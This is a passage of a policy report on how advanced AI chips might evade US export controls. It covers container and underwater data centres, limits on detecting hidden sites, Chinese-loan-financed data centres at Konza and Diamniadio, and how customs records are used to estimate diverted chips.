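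Someone will probably build a container that can take the full rack. ZTE already sells a "micro module" for racks of 250 kilowatts and more, and liquid-cooling units of up to 1,500 kilowatts, but it does not claim the 250 kilowatts for its container. Nvidia's GB200 racks need both liquid and air cooling, while its newest rack, Vera Rubin, uses only liquid and accepts water at 45°C. Outside air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so even a site in the tropics could cool the water with fans instead of chillers.

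### A possible route without a known case

The published smuggling cases involve chips, servers and racks. The US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* describes how a man named Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. In another case, prosecutors allege that a group sent 400 older A100 chips to China. Law enforcement stopped the group's next two exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s, according to the department's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*.

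In September 2026, C4ADS, the research group that also studied Megaspeed's ownership, traced restricted chips to China by three routes. Chinese universities bought some as part of larger contracts, and others came through trading companies in Southeast Asia and India. The largest category was purchases through shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS did not list shipments of finished container modules among these routes.

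The size of a container data centre would not stop anyone from trying to smuggle it. A 40-foot container is much bigger than one of Nvidia's large racks, but ports are built to handle containers. Jensen Huang once said the racks themselves were too large to smuggle, a remark The Straits Times recalled when one, two metres tall, turned up in Shanghai.

A better explanation for the lack of cases is that nobody has needed modules. A smuggler who wants chips in China can send servers in ordinary boxes, and a container full of cooling equipment would only cost more and attract attention. A Chinese company that wanted to use chips abroad could rent them in an existing building. The November 2026 restrictions on renting may make other arrangements more attractive. For now, modules are a possible way round the controls, but there are no known cases of their use.

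Container modules would suit a buyer in a hurry, or one who wanted to use a site without a data centre. Megaspeed, for instance, had chips in warehouses and probably lacked the electricity to run them all. Modules could have housed the chips within months, but only if Megaspeed had found the power. The 1-megawatt site in the example is also a tenth of the size at which BIS advises sellers to look more closely at a data centre.

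Relocation could matter more for enforcement, because a self-contained module is easier to move after an inspection than a hall full of racks. The operator still has to disconnect the power and fibre, make the cooling system safe to transport, and have a second site ready with everything the first one had. ZTE's two-storey structure would have to be dismantled first. Electricity use at the old site would also fall to zero, which an inspector could see from the bills.

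Getting the chips is the hardest part, and a module does not help with that. Somebody still has to buy 95 servers, and the headquarters test and BIS's warning signs for sellers apply as they would to a purchase for an ordinary building. The owner may also have trouble keeping the machines running, since Nvidia gives "restricted products" no support or repairs, according to a company spokesman quoted in TechSpot's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia*.

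### What outsiders can detect at different sizes

The chance of finding an undeclared site would depend mostly on its size. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the size at which each detection method stops working. They had future treaties on AI in mind, but the physical problem is the same for export controls. They assume each H100-equivalent needs about 1 kilowatt.

Satellites can pick out a data centre by its cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat from a building of only about 2,000 square metres, so the operator installs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are normally found at much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

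A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The H100 version of the 12-million-TPP site would be a little smaller than this. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a single container, and its outdoor condensers look like the air-conditioning units that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside, and the country they fly over can refuse them access to its airspace.

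The evidence for a 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, if the power company cooperates. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. But a steady 10 megawatts could be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. The world also has between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size, most of which have nothing to do with smuggled chips. Smaller sites are harder to pick out, since a 1-megawatt site resembles a large hospital or a cold store and a 100-kilowatt site is one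 of millions of ordinary customers. An operator with its own generators doesn't appear in the power company's records, although the fuel deliveries might attract attention.

Informants and documents can reveal a site of any size, but a small site has fewer workers and appears in fewer permits and contracts. These sources are also more useful for identifying owners than for locating buildings. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would trace many of the other 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

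All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

Their sizes are already out of date for the newest chips. Satellites detect heat and power companies detect electricity use, and a Vera Rubin rack produces much less heat and uses much less electricity for the same work. On the figures above, 10,000 H100-equivalents of Rubin racks would draw about 2.8 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt threshold. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 55 racks, or some 35,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. The BIS advice to look more closely at sites of 10 megawatts has the same weakness, because a site just below that size can hold more computing power with each generation of chips.

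Several small sites might also work together. Developers are finding ways for chips to exchange results less often during training, so the links between buildings can be slower. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a determined state could split a job for 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They argue that a state could afford this even if it cost 30% more. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could hide it. With containers of 758 H100s, the same job would take about 130 sites, which would be much harder to coordinate than 20.

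Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding data centres. Fewer than 20 plants can make the chips, whereas hundreds or thousands of data centres are large enough to matter. More than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. The Megaspeed case also supports tracking chips, because the company's main sites were known, and a satellite image would not have shown who owned the company or whether all its chips were still in the region.

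### Sealed data centres under the sea

A data centre on the seabed would be better hidden than one in a shipping container, but technicians could not get inside. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could secretly train a large model underwater, using 100,000 H100-equivalents as their test case.

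Existing underwater data centres are much smaller. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The cylinder was about as long as a 40-foot container, held 12 racks, drew 240 kilowatts and had no GPUs. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft said this was because dry nitrogen inside the cylinder prevented corrosion and nobody was there to knock cables loose. The company ended the project in 2024.

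The Chinese company Highlander is the only commercial operator of underwater data centres. Its second module off Hainan added about 400 servers in February 2025, and a newer site near Shanghai, which is only partly under water, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. Highlander has not said which chips it uses. An American start-up, NetworkOcean, says it has reserved 2,048 H100s, but two Californian agencies objected that it lacked permits for a test in San Francisco Bay.

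A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that it would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, though no independently verified capsule has run at 2 megawatts. They consider the electricity and cooling manageable because undersea cables already carry far more power and the sea takes away the heat.

Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can deal with some of them, but common faults in the optical links between chips require someone to unplug and replug a connector or clean dust off a fibre. Natick's low failure rate offers little reassurance because it came from ordinary servers, and nitrogen does not prevent faults in the optical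 links.

In a sealed capsule, a failed part stays off until a ship lifts the capsule out of the water. The American company Subsea Cloud says it can retrieve one of its lighter capsules in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has verified this at scale. A state could install many spare chips and links instead, at great expense and with long delays. A container on land is much easier to repair. At Meta's rate, the 758 H100s in the earlier example would be interrupted about every three days, and a technician could open the door and fix the fault.

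Such a cluster would be hard to find once it was running. Currents would usually disperse the heat before it showed at the surface, and satellite cameras and radar cannot detect equipment 35 metres down. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, and it would be hard to tell a data centre from other electrical equipment at sea by its sound.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables that the cluster would need, and they normally broadcast their positions. Repairs would then keep bringing ships back to the same spot. Teague and colleagues think a state that wanted to hide a cluster would find it easier to build underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention.

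## State loans for data centres abroad: Konza and Diamniadio

Chinese state banks have financed many data centres in developing countries by lending to governments, which use the money to hire Chinese contractors. In theory, a government that is free to buy Nvidia chips could install them in one of these data centres and let Chinese developers use them over the network. Two sites, Konza in Kenya and Diamniadio in Senegal, are documented well enough to test this idea. There is no public evidence that either has advanced accelerators or that Chinese developers use them.

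### How the Konza loan works

A concessional loan has easier terms than the borrower could get on the market. China's main concessional lender is the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state bank with a mandate to promote Chinese industry abroad. It often ties a loan to a contract with a Chinese company.

In June 2017, Huawei signed a contract for a national data centre, a city network, and public-safety and traffic systems at Konza, a planned technology city about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*, an entry in a database of Chinese development finance, the bank agreed in April 2019 to lend Kenya's government 1.225 billion yuan, about $173 million at the time, to pay Huawei. The loan has a fixed interest rate of 2% a year, plus a commitment fee of 0.5%. The first repayment fell due in March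 2026, after a seven-year grace period, and the last is due in September 2038.

AidData puts the loan's "grant element", the share that amounts to a gift, at 55.6%. The formula is:

Grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ amount lent)

Present value depends on the discount rate, the annual rate used to reduce the value of future payments. A rate of 10% with half-yearly repayments gives AidData's figure. At 5%, the grant element would be only about 28%, so the benefit to Kenya depends on what it would have paid to borrow elsewhere.

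Kenya owes the money, but the bank pays it directly to Huawei. Kenya's auditor-general, Nancy Gathungu, objected that the lender could not produce documents to support 4.4 billion shillings of these payments, according to Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment*. The Star's *ICT agency censured over unclear payments for Konza City project* (2022) reported that she later questioned 12.5 billion shillings of the lender's payments, about a fifth of it for the data centre. Missing paperwork makes it harder for outsiders to check what Huawei delivered, though it does not prove that anyone misused the money.

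The Kenyan National Treasury's *Terms of Reference for Transaction Advisory Services for the Konza Cloud Expansion* (2026) describes the Konza data centre as government-owned, so neither the bank nor Huawei owns the building. The Konza Technopolis Development Authority, a state corporation, is responsible for the data centre. It is looking for a private partner to finance an expansion and run the site, but would keep ownership of the core infrastructure.

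The data centre earns far too little to repay the loan. Its revenue averaged 126 million shillings a year over three years, according to Konza Technopolis' *Konza Cloud Expansion and Smart City Facilities Feasibility Study Report* (2026). If Kenya borrows the full amount and repays it in equal instalments, the principal alone will cost about 94 million yuan a year, or 1.3 billion shillings at the 2019 exchange rate. That is ten times the revenue. The comparison is a little unfair, because the loan also paid for cameras and traffic systems, and the central government owes the debt. Still, Konza has good reason to welcome tenants who pay on time. Pulse Kenya's *Konza Technopolis* reports that the authority's revenue fell by 19.6% in 2025, partly because cloud customers paid late.

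### What Diamniadio cost

Published costs for Senegal's national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, range from $18.2 million to $150 million. The lowest figure is almost certainly a conversion error. Data Center Dynamics' *A new Government data center is being built in Senegal* gave the cost as 46 billion CFA francs ($18.2 million). Financial Afrik's *Le Sénégal se dote d'un data center de type Tiers 3* (2021) used a rate of about 563 francs to the dollar, which makes 46 billion francs about $82 million. Mandira Bagwandeen of Stellenbosch University has since repeated the $18.2 million figure in an essay on the same Georgetown University page as Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (2025).

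The highest figure given for the Diamniadio data centre, $150 million, also covers other projects. South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management* said that China Eximbank had funded the data centre with that amount, but according to Financial Afrik it was for the whole of Smart Sénégal, a five-part programme that also included a submarine cable and public wifi.

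AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* lists a loan of 1.05 billion yuan and a grant of 200 million yuan for the programme's first phase, both signed in February 2018. The loan is worth about $160 million in 2023 dollars, so it is probably the same loan as the $150 million one, but AidData is not certain because Senegal's finance ministry dates a $150 million loan to August 2018. A Boston University database also lists a $148 million loan for the data centre in 2021, which AidData could not corroborate. All three records may refer to one loan, so adding them up could count it three times. AidData's terms for the February 2018 loan (2% interest over 20 years, with five years' grace) are assumptions based on the type of loan, whereas Konza's are specific to that agreement.

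Even $82 million may be more than the building cost. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 530 million government concessional loan* describes an earlier loan, from 2015, for 2,565 kilometres of fibre and a data centre at Diamniadio. Georgetown University's *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar* puts the financing for that project at $85 million. This is close to 46 billion francs, so the 46 billion may be the cost of the fibre and the data centre together. Alternatively, the two loans may have paid for different parts of the site.

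A €15 million loan from the European Investment Bank covered the construction and certification of Mauritania's new state data centre, according to the European External Action Service's *Construction of a Datacenter in Nouakchott, Mauritania* (2025). This is only a rough guide to the cost of Diamniadio's data centre, since the two sites may differ in size. The Diamniadio centre probably cost no more than about $82 million, and possibly much less.

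### Why governments borrow, and what critics fear

The borrowers' main stated reason for building the data centres is to keep data at home. Kenya's Treasury says the country's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires sensitive and personal data to be stored and processed in Kenya. According to Konza's feasibility study, a shortage of local capacity has driven some institutions to foreign data centres. At Diamniadio's opening in June 2021, Senegal's president, Macky Sall, ordered the government to move all its data there, including data held abroad. Mauritania gave the same reason for a data centre with European finance, so the reason is not limited to projects with Chinese loans.

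Huawei makes borrowing easy by offering equipment, services and Chinese credit together. In 2021 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, counted 70 Huawei cloud and e-government deals in 41 countries. Chinese money financed nearly every deal for which the center could identify the source of funding.

Critics worry mostly about spying. Bagwandeen points to cyber-espionage against the African Union and Kenya's government, and to fears that Beijing could use Chinese-built systems to access national data. She adds that US intelligence agencies have collected such data too. Henry Tugendhat of the US Institute of Peace asked in the South China Morning Post whether Huawei's technicians would keep running Diamniadio after handing it over.

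John Tanui, Kenya's senior civil servant for ICT, ran the Konza authority for more than seven years and was previously an executive at Huawei, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Konza Technopolis Development Authority* (2026). Such careers are common in a small industry, and his does not show that Huawei has any control over the site.

Poor record-keeping is a more practical concern. Nation's *Fibreoptic project cost is unknown, Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu concludes* reports that Kenya's ICT Authority had no register of the equipment it had bought for the national fibre network, so auditors struggled to locate it. If a government kept similar records for controlled chips, an inspector would have trouble finding the chips.

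A contractor with enough access to read a government's files might also be able to run its own programs on the government's computers. But training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so it would be much harder to hide from whoever pays the electricity bill than copying files, which takes little power.

### What the sites hold

Konza's electricity figures make a hidden AI cluster unlikely. The Kenyan National Treasury's *Addendum 3-RFP for Provision of Transaction Advisory Services* (2026), which answers companies bidding to advise on the expansion, says the computers draw about 300 kilowatts. About 100 of the 144 racks are in use, so the average is about 3 kilowatts per rack. Even if everything else were switched off, 300 kilowatts would run only 29 eight-chip H100 servers at 10.2 kilowatts each, or 232 chips.

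The rest of the description fits an ordinary government cloud. Konza hosts 145 government institutions, and its 1,292 terabytes of storage are full, while only 41% of its processing capacity is in use. An AI developer would be more likely to run out of processors than disks. The feasibility study gives lower counts of institutions and occupied racks but describes the same kind of site, with virtual servers, storage and networking for public bodies and a few dozen businesses.

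Kenya's National Treasury has contradicted itself about whether the Konza expansion includes AI chips. On 30 March 2026, it told bidders in its *Addendum 2-RFP for Provision of Transaction Advisory Services* (2026) that clusters of GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use, "are planned". Two weeks later, the Treasury said that the expansion did not explicitly include any and that the government expected to provide them separately. Neither answer suggests that Konza already had a cluster. Cassava Technologies, a private company, was to provide Kenya's first rentable AI servers at its own site in Nairobi, according to Mwanaspoti's *UK-based firm Cassava to deploy Kenya's first rentable AI servers*.

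Less is known about Diamniadio. Huawei supplied equipment for a site with 500 square metres of hosting space and 1,000 terabytes of storage. Data Center Map's *Diamniadio National Datacenter* lists a state company, Sénégal Numérique, as the operator and says customers can rent whole or partial cabinets. A Chinese company could presumably rent one, but there is no sign that any has. Without a figure for the site's electricity use, it is impossible to put the same kind of limit on what it might be running.

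### Could a borrower buy chips for a Chinese user?

The hypothesis starts from a difference in the law. Kenya and Senegal were not among the countries for which the October 2023 rule required a licence, so an exporter could send H100 servers to either government without the licence that a sale to a Chinese buyer would require.

The tied loan makes controlled chips harder to buy, because the contractor, Huawei, is on the Entity List. A seller needs a licence if a listed company buys the goods, receives them at any stage, or is the final user, and a contractor that builds a complete data centre normally buys the servers and takes delivery. An unlisted Chinese contractor would do little better, because the headquarters test would apply.

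A government could avoid this by hiring the contractor only for the building and buying the servers itself from an American company. The seller might then not need a licence, as long as it did not know of a hidden Chinese user. But the government would have to find other money for the servers, since the loan pays only for the Chinese contract. Konza may soon have this option. Its feasibility study considers both Huawei and Dell or HP servers for the expansion, and a private partner rather than China Eximbank would provide much of the finance.

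A state-owned operator that rented to a Chinese tenant would face the same legal risks as any other operator, since BIS's statements on the subject do not obviously exempt it.

Power and cooling are the next obstacle. Konza is certified for 706 kilowatts of computers, of which about 400 are spare. Each rack is designed for 6 to 7.5 kilowatts, which is too little for even one H100 server at full load. The Kenya Revenue Authority's *Lot 1 Category 1 Data Center Facility Infrastructure*, a document for the authority's own cooling upgrade, says AI racks commonly exceed 10 to 30 kilowatts.

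New chips make a small site more useful, though. The spare 400 kilowatts would run two of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, or about 1,270 H100-equivalents, if Kenya installed the right cooling. Konza plans to expand to between 1 and 2 megawatts. At 2 megawatts, it could hold 11 Rubin racks, or about 7,000 H100-equivalents, if it held nothing else. That cluster would be valuable to a start-up but small for Huawei, whose own data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

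Fibre is less of a problem than one might expect. Nine internet providers serve Konza, and a submarine cable carrying more than 100 gigabits per second was due to be connected to Diamniadio at the end of 2021. At that speed, transferring the 80 terabytes that Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia on hard drives would take less than two hours. The data centre has to share the cable with the rest of the country, but even a tenth of the capacity would be enough to transfer them within a day.

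The best argument against the hypothesis is that there are easier ways to get chips. Huawei signed the Konza contract in 2017 and the data centre opened in the early 2020s, whereas Datasection's first 5,000 chips for Tencent arrived in Osaka a month after the contract. A developer who wanted capacity in Kenya could also try a private operator, which does not have to answer auditors and bidders in public. The Standard's *Kenya's dilemma in balancing power shortages, UN green goals* reports that Airtel Africa has broken ground on a 44-megawatt data centre for cloud and AI work, more than 60 times Konza's present capacity.

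### Contract terms that would give access

A lender or contractor has the right to use what a borrower buys with a loan only if the loan agreement, the construction contract or a separate service contract grants it.

The most direct term would reserve capacity. The government might promise a Chinese customer a fixed share of the computing power for several years, or repay part of the loan in computing time, much as some oil producers repay Chinese loans with oil. In effect, the government would be renting out computing power. If the share were more than half, a licence would be needed in BIS's view.

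An operating contract with no reference to China could have a similar effect. A contractor that manages the servers holds the administrator accounts, and the contract might let it sell unused capacity to customers of its choice. Kenya plans to expand Konza through a public-private partnership, in which a private company would design, finance and operate the expansion before transferring it to the government. Access to the machines will depend more on which company is chosen and who approves its customers than on the 2019 loan.

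The contractor could also keep ownership of the servers, as Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does with Outposts, the racks it installs and manages on customers' premises. Whitehead (2026), in *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*, reports that Konza has signed an agreement with AWS that covers an Outpost. Musoba (2026), in *Konza, AWS Explore Local Cloud Outpost, Startup Center in Kenya*, describes the plan as exploratory. A Chinese supplier could do the same, but it would then be the recipient of the chips and would need the licence that the scheme was meant to avoid.

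Lenders sometimes also take equipment as security, or the right to step in and run a project if the borrower defaults. Either would give China Eximbank access only after a default, and a foreign court might have to enforce it. An ordinary maintenance contract gives even less access. It may let engineers log in to fix faults, but using the machines for their own work would breach the contract.

AidData's entries for Konza and Diamniadio mention none of these terms, but they summarise the finance and might leave out a clause in a service contract. An investigator would learn more from the operating contract and the list of administrator accounts than from the interest rate.

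### Public money for AI computing since 2025

The United States now wants to use public finance to spread its own AI technology. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 calls for other countries to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards. An executive order that month set up a programme to promote packages of American AI exports, which can include chips and data-centre equipment. It also directed agencies to support these packages with tools such as loans and guarantees.

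*China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* (Lee, 2026) argues that better technology will not be enough for the United States, because China offers developing countries immediate benefits and warnings about dependence on Chinese systems do little to deter them. Lee thinks the main contest is in Thailand, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia and Brunei, which want to catch up quickly without tying themselves to one side. Google sponsored the research and sells cloud services in the region, so it has an interest in the conclusion that Washington should do more.

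American loans would put more controlled chips in countries where Chinese companies might rent them. But a public lender can attach conditions that an ordinary seller might find hard to impose, such as regular counts of the chips or approval of large tenants. The loans could strengthen or weaken the controls, depending on whether the lender insists on such conditions when the borrower also has a Chinese offer.

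Governments can also give away computing time and keep the chips. In February 2026 the AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced 1.5 million GPU hours for 130 African innovators under Italy's Mattei Plan for Africa, with the Italian supercomputing consortium Cineca. That equals about 170 chips running for a year, or an average of about 11,500 hours per recipient. Because this aid is provided through remote access, the donor can end it without recovering any hardware.

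China has less to offer in AI chips than in ordinary data centres. Besides the export shortage that Tan described, Huawei needs its own chips for sites like the one in Inner Mongolia. A borrower would also take a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US rules. A loan-financed data centre full of Ascends would be of little use to Chinese developers, who can already buy those chips at home.

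## What port and customs records show: Aivres's exports and the C4ADS shipments

Servers for a data centre abroad must be declared when they cross a border, whoever pays for the data centre. Private firms collect many of these declarations and sell them in searchable form. Most of the large sums reported in the press for Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia come from this trade data, including the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed imported. The data are good evidence of who sold computers to whom and when, but weaker evidence of how many chips the computers contained, and they often don't show where the goods went after the first country they reached.

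### Who files the records and who can buy them

A shipping line issues a bill of lading when it takes cargo on board, both as a receipt and as a contract to carry the goods. Carriers also send the details to US customs, which releases them to firms that clean and sell the data. S&P Global's *Access U.S. customs trade data through bill of lading search* lists the fields in its database, PIERS, which include the ship and voyage, the shipping line, the shipper and, for US imports only, the consignee, which is the company due to receive the goods. Shippers can ask US customs to keep their names confidential, according to IHS Markit, which used to run PIERS. S&P Global says in *Bill of Lading (PIERS)* that it loads the records within hours of receiving them.

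But these US records cover only cargo that travels by water, and AI servers usually go by air. Panjiva, another database, lists just 153 US import shipments for Nvidia since 2007, partly because the factories deliver most of Nvidia's hardware straight to other companies. Even so, a search of US bills of lading for AI chips would miss nearly the whole trade.

Customs declarations are more useful. The importer or exporter files one with the local customs authority, often through a broker, whether the goods travel by sea, air or road. It normally gives a description, a tariff code, a quantity, a declared value and the names of the companies involved. Many governments keep declarations confidential, but S&P Global sells import and export records with company names for India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Turkey and several Latin American countries. ImportGenius, the source of the Aivres figures, lists similar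 coverage and announced in 2025 that it would add Indonesia.

Neither list includes Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong or Malaysia, the main stops between Nvidia's factories and a possible buyer in China. Malaysian records are evidently for sale somewhere, because Cryptopolitan reported that the firm Big Trade Data compiled them for the Megaspeed count. *ImportGenius*, Bellingcat's guide for investigators, says only that the company ImportGenius draws on public records, customs agencies and trade databases, which is too vague to judge how complete its records are for any one country.

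Tariff codes are meant for charging customs duty. Countries share the first six digits and add their own after that. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) puts most GPUs under the American code 8473.30.1180, but it compares countries using only the six-digit code, 8473.30, because many do not report all ten digits. The shorter code covers computer parts and accessories, including memory modules and motherboards. Complete servers fall under heading 8471, along with ordinary computers. Neither code shows whether a chip is powerful enough to need a US licence.

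Governments add up the declarations and publish the totals by code and partner country, without company names. These statistics usually take one to two months to reach users, according to Descartes Datamyne's *Asia & Australasia Coverage*. Taiwan's come out faster. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) shows that the figure for Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia in April 2025, over $2.74 billion, was public by 12 May. These exports had totalled $3.6 billion in the first quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*.

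Calling these figures "GPU exports" overstates what they measure. Taiwan counts computers separately from computer parts, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* says only that the parts "may include" AI accelerators. The surge was also part of the rush to buy ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, and it is impossible to tell lawful buyers from smugglers in a monthly total.

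Port data, such as ship positions and the movements of numbered containers, show that a container moved between two places but not what it held. For air freight, the airline or a forwarder issues an air waybill, which lists the sender, recipient, airports, number of pieces and weight. Waybills would be useful for tracing this trade, but they are much harder to buy than sea records. Flight trackers show the aircraft but not its cargo.

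### From a declared value to a number of chips

An analyst checks whether chips have gone missing by comparing a company's imports with its re-exports and the chips it has installed. Customs entries often list a value but no chip model, so the analyst has to assume a price.

Take an invented company in Malaysia that imports servers worth $200 million and declares $20 million of re-exports to Indonesia. An inspector counts 450 servers in its data centre, each with eight chips, and finds none in storage. The calculation is:

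Missing chips = 8 × [(imports − re-exports) ÷ price per server − servers installed]

At $250,000 per server, the remaining $180 million should have bought 720 servers. The inspector found 450, so 270 servers, or 2,160 chips, seem to be missing. Other prices give other answers:

| Assumed price per server | Servers that should be there | Servers installed | Chips that seem to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
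| $200,000 | 900 | 450 | 3,600 |
| $250,000 | 720 | 450 | 2,160 |
| $400,000 | 450 | 450 | 0 |

If the servers cost $400,000 each, nothing is missing and the analyst has inferred smuggling from a wrong price. A pricing error in the other direction would hide real smuggling.

Real prices vary at least this much. Megaspeed paid Aivres about $244,000 for each server with H100 or H200 chips. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* describes a Chinese credit registry entry for 128 eight-chip servers, valued at up to $450,000 each. The entry did not name the chips, but the computing power it listed is close to that of H100s. An eight-chip B300 server cost around $1 million on China's grey market in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. Per chip, that is more than twice what Datasection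 was to pay for its B300s in Sydney.

A declared quantity helps only if the analyst knows what a "unit" is. In the smuggling case against a man named Hsu, his company bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, so an entry for 60 units could mean 60 chips or as many as 480. Here the price shows that the units were baseboards, because $180,000 each is far too much for a single H100. Chinese procurement documents can be even vaguer. One contract in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists network switches, storage and a Huawei server together as "1 lot".

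### Aivres's $5.6 billion

From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia, according to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. This included more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The newspaper and ImportGenius analysed trade records. Reporters compared these with corporate documents and supply contracts, and visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California. Commercially available US shipping records omit air freight and the recipients of exports, so the figures probably come largely from import declarations in the destination countries.

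The $3 billion would be about 69,000 Blackwells at the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid Aivres, or about 67,000 at the price Megaspeed paid for its racks. The two prices are close because both companies bought similar goods from Aivres. At the $54,000 per chip that Datasection paid in Osaka, the count would be about 55,000. All three counts are too high if much of the money went on network equipment.

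The recipients included Megaspeed and, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*, Aolani. Adding the Aivres total to Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would double-count the servers that Aivres sold to Megaspeed.

These sales are as consistent with server rental as with smuggling. A server meant for rental and one that later disappears look the same when they arrive in Malaysia, and IBTimes UK notes that the records do not establish any illegal transfer to China. Some retellings dropped this distinction. For example, Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* reported the $5.6 billion of exports to Southeast Asia as $5.6 billion of chips supplied to China.

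The Times did find other shipments that reached China. Inspur's foreign subsidiaries sent technology to an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia, which was shipping expensive servers to a Chinese company called Maginfra. Over six months, Maginfra imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia. ImportGenius identified over 1,500 of them as likely AI machines by price alone, because the entries had no description of the chips. Even if those servers accounted for the whole $700 million, their average price would have been about $467,000. That would be enough for eight Hopper chips, or eight Blackwells at Datasection's prices, but a server with a lot of expensive memory, or with weaker chips that China could lawfully buy, might also have a high price.

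Maginfra has no direct formal link to Inspur, but it is government-owned, its registered office is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and many of its patents name inventors who have worked for Inspur. William George, ImportGenius's research director, believes there is a state-sponsored network for evading the controls. His firm has a commercial interest because it sells the data, but the corporate evidence makes a coincidence unlikely.

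The US government granted Maginfra a licence for H200s in 2026. Shipments under that licence would be legal, so investigators would need to compare the date and chip model of each import with its terms. Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not respond to the Times. Nvidia said that it does not support diverted products and that it sells to well-known partners who work with it to comply with the rules.

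### The 50 shipments that C4ADS found

C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records for shipments whose paperwork named restricted Nvidia GPUs. It found 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the chips were A100s, H100s and the AD102 series, which Nvidia uses in its top gaming cards and some data-centre products.

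Searching by chip name requires fewer assumptions than searching by price, because the analyst doesn't have to infer from an entry's value that it contains H100s, but it finds far less. At the price of Hsu's baseboards, $13.4 million would buy about 600 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, more than a thousand times as many. Epoch's figure is uncertain, but C4ADS itself says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and most smugglers presumably leave the name out.

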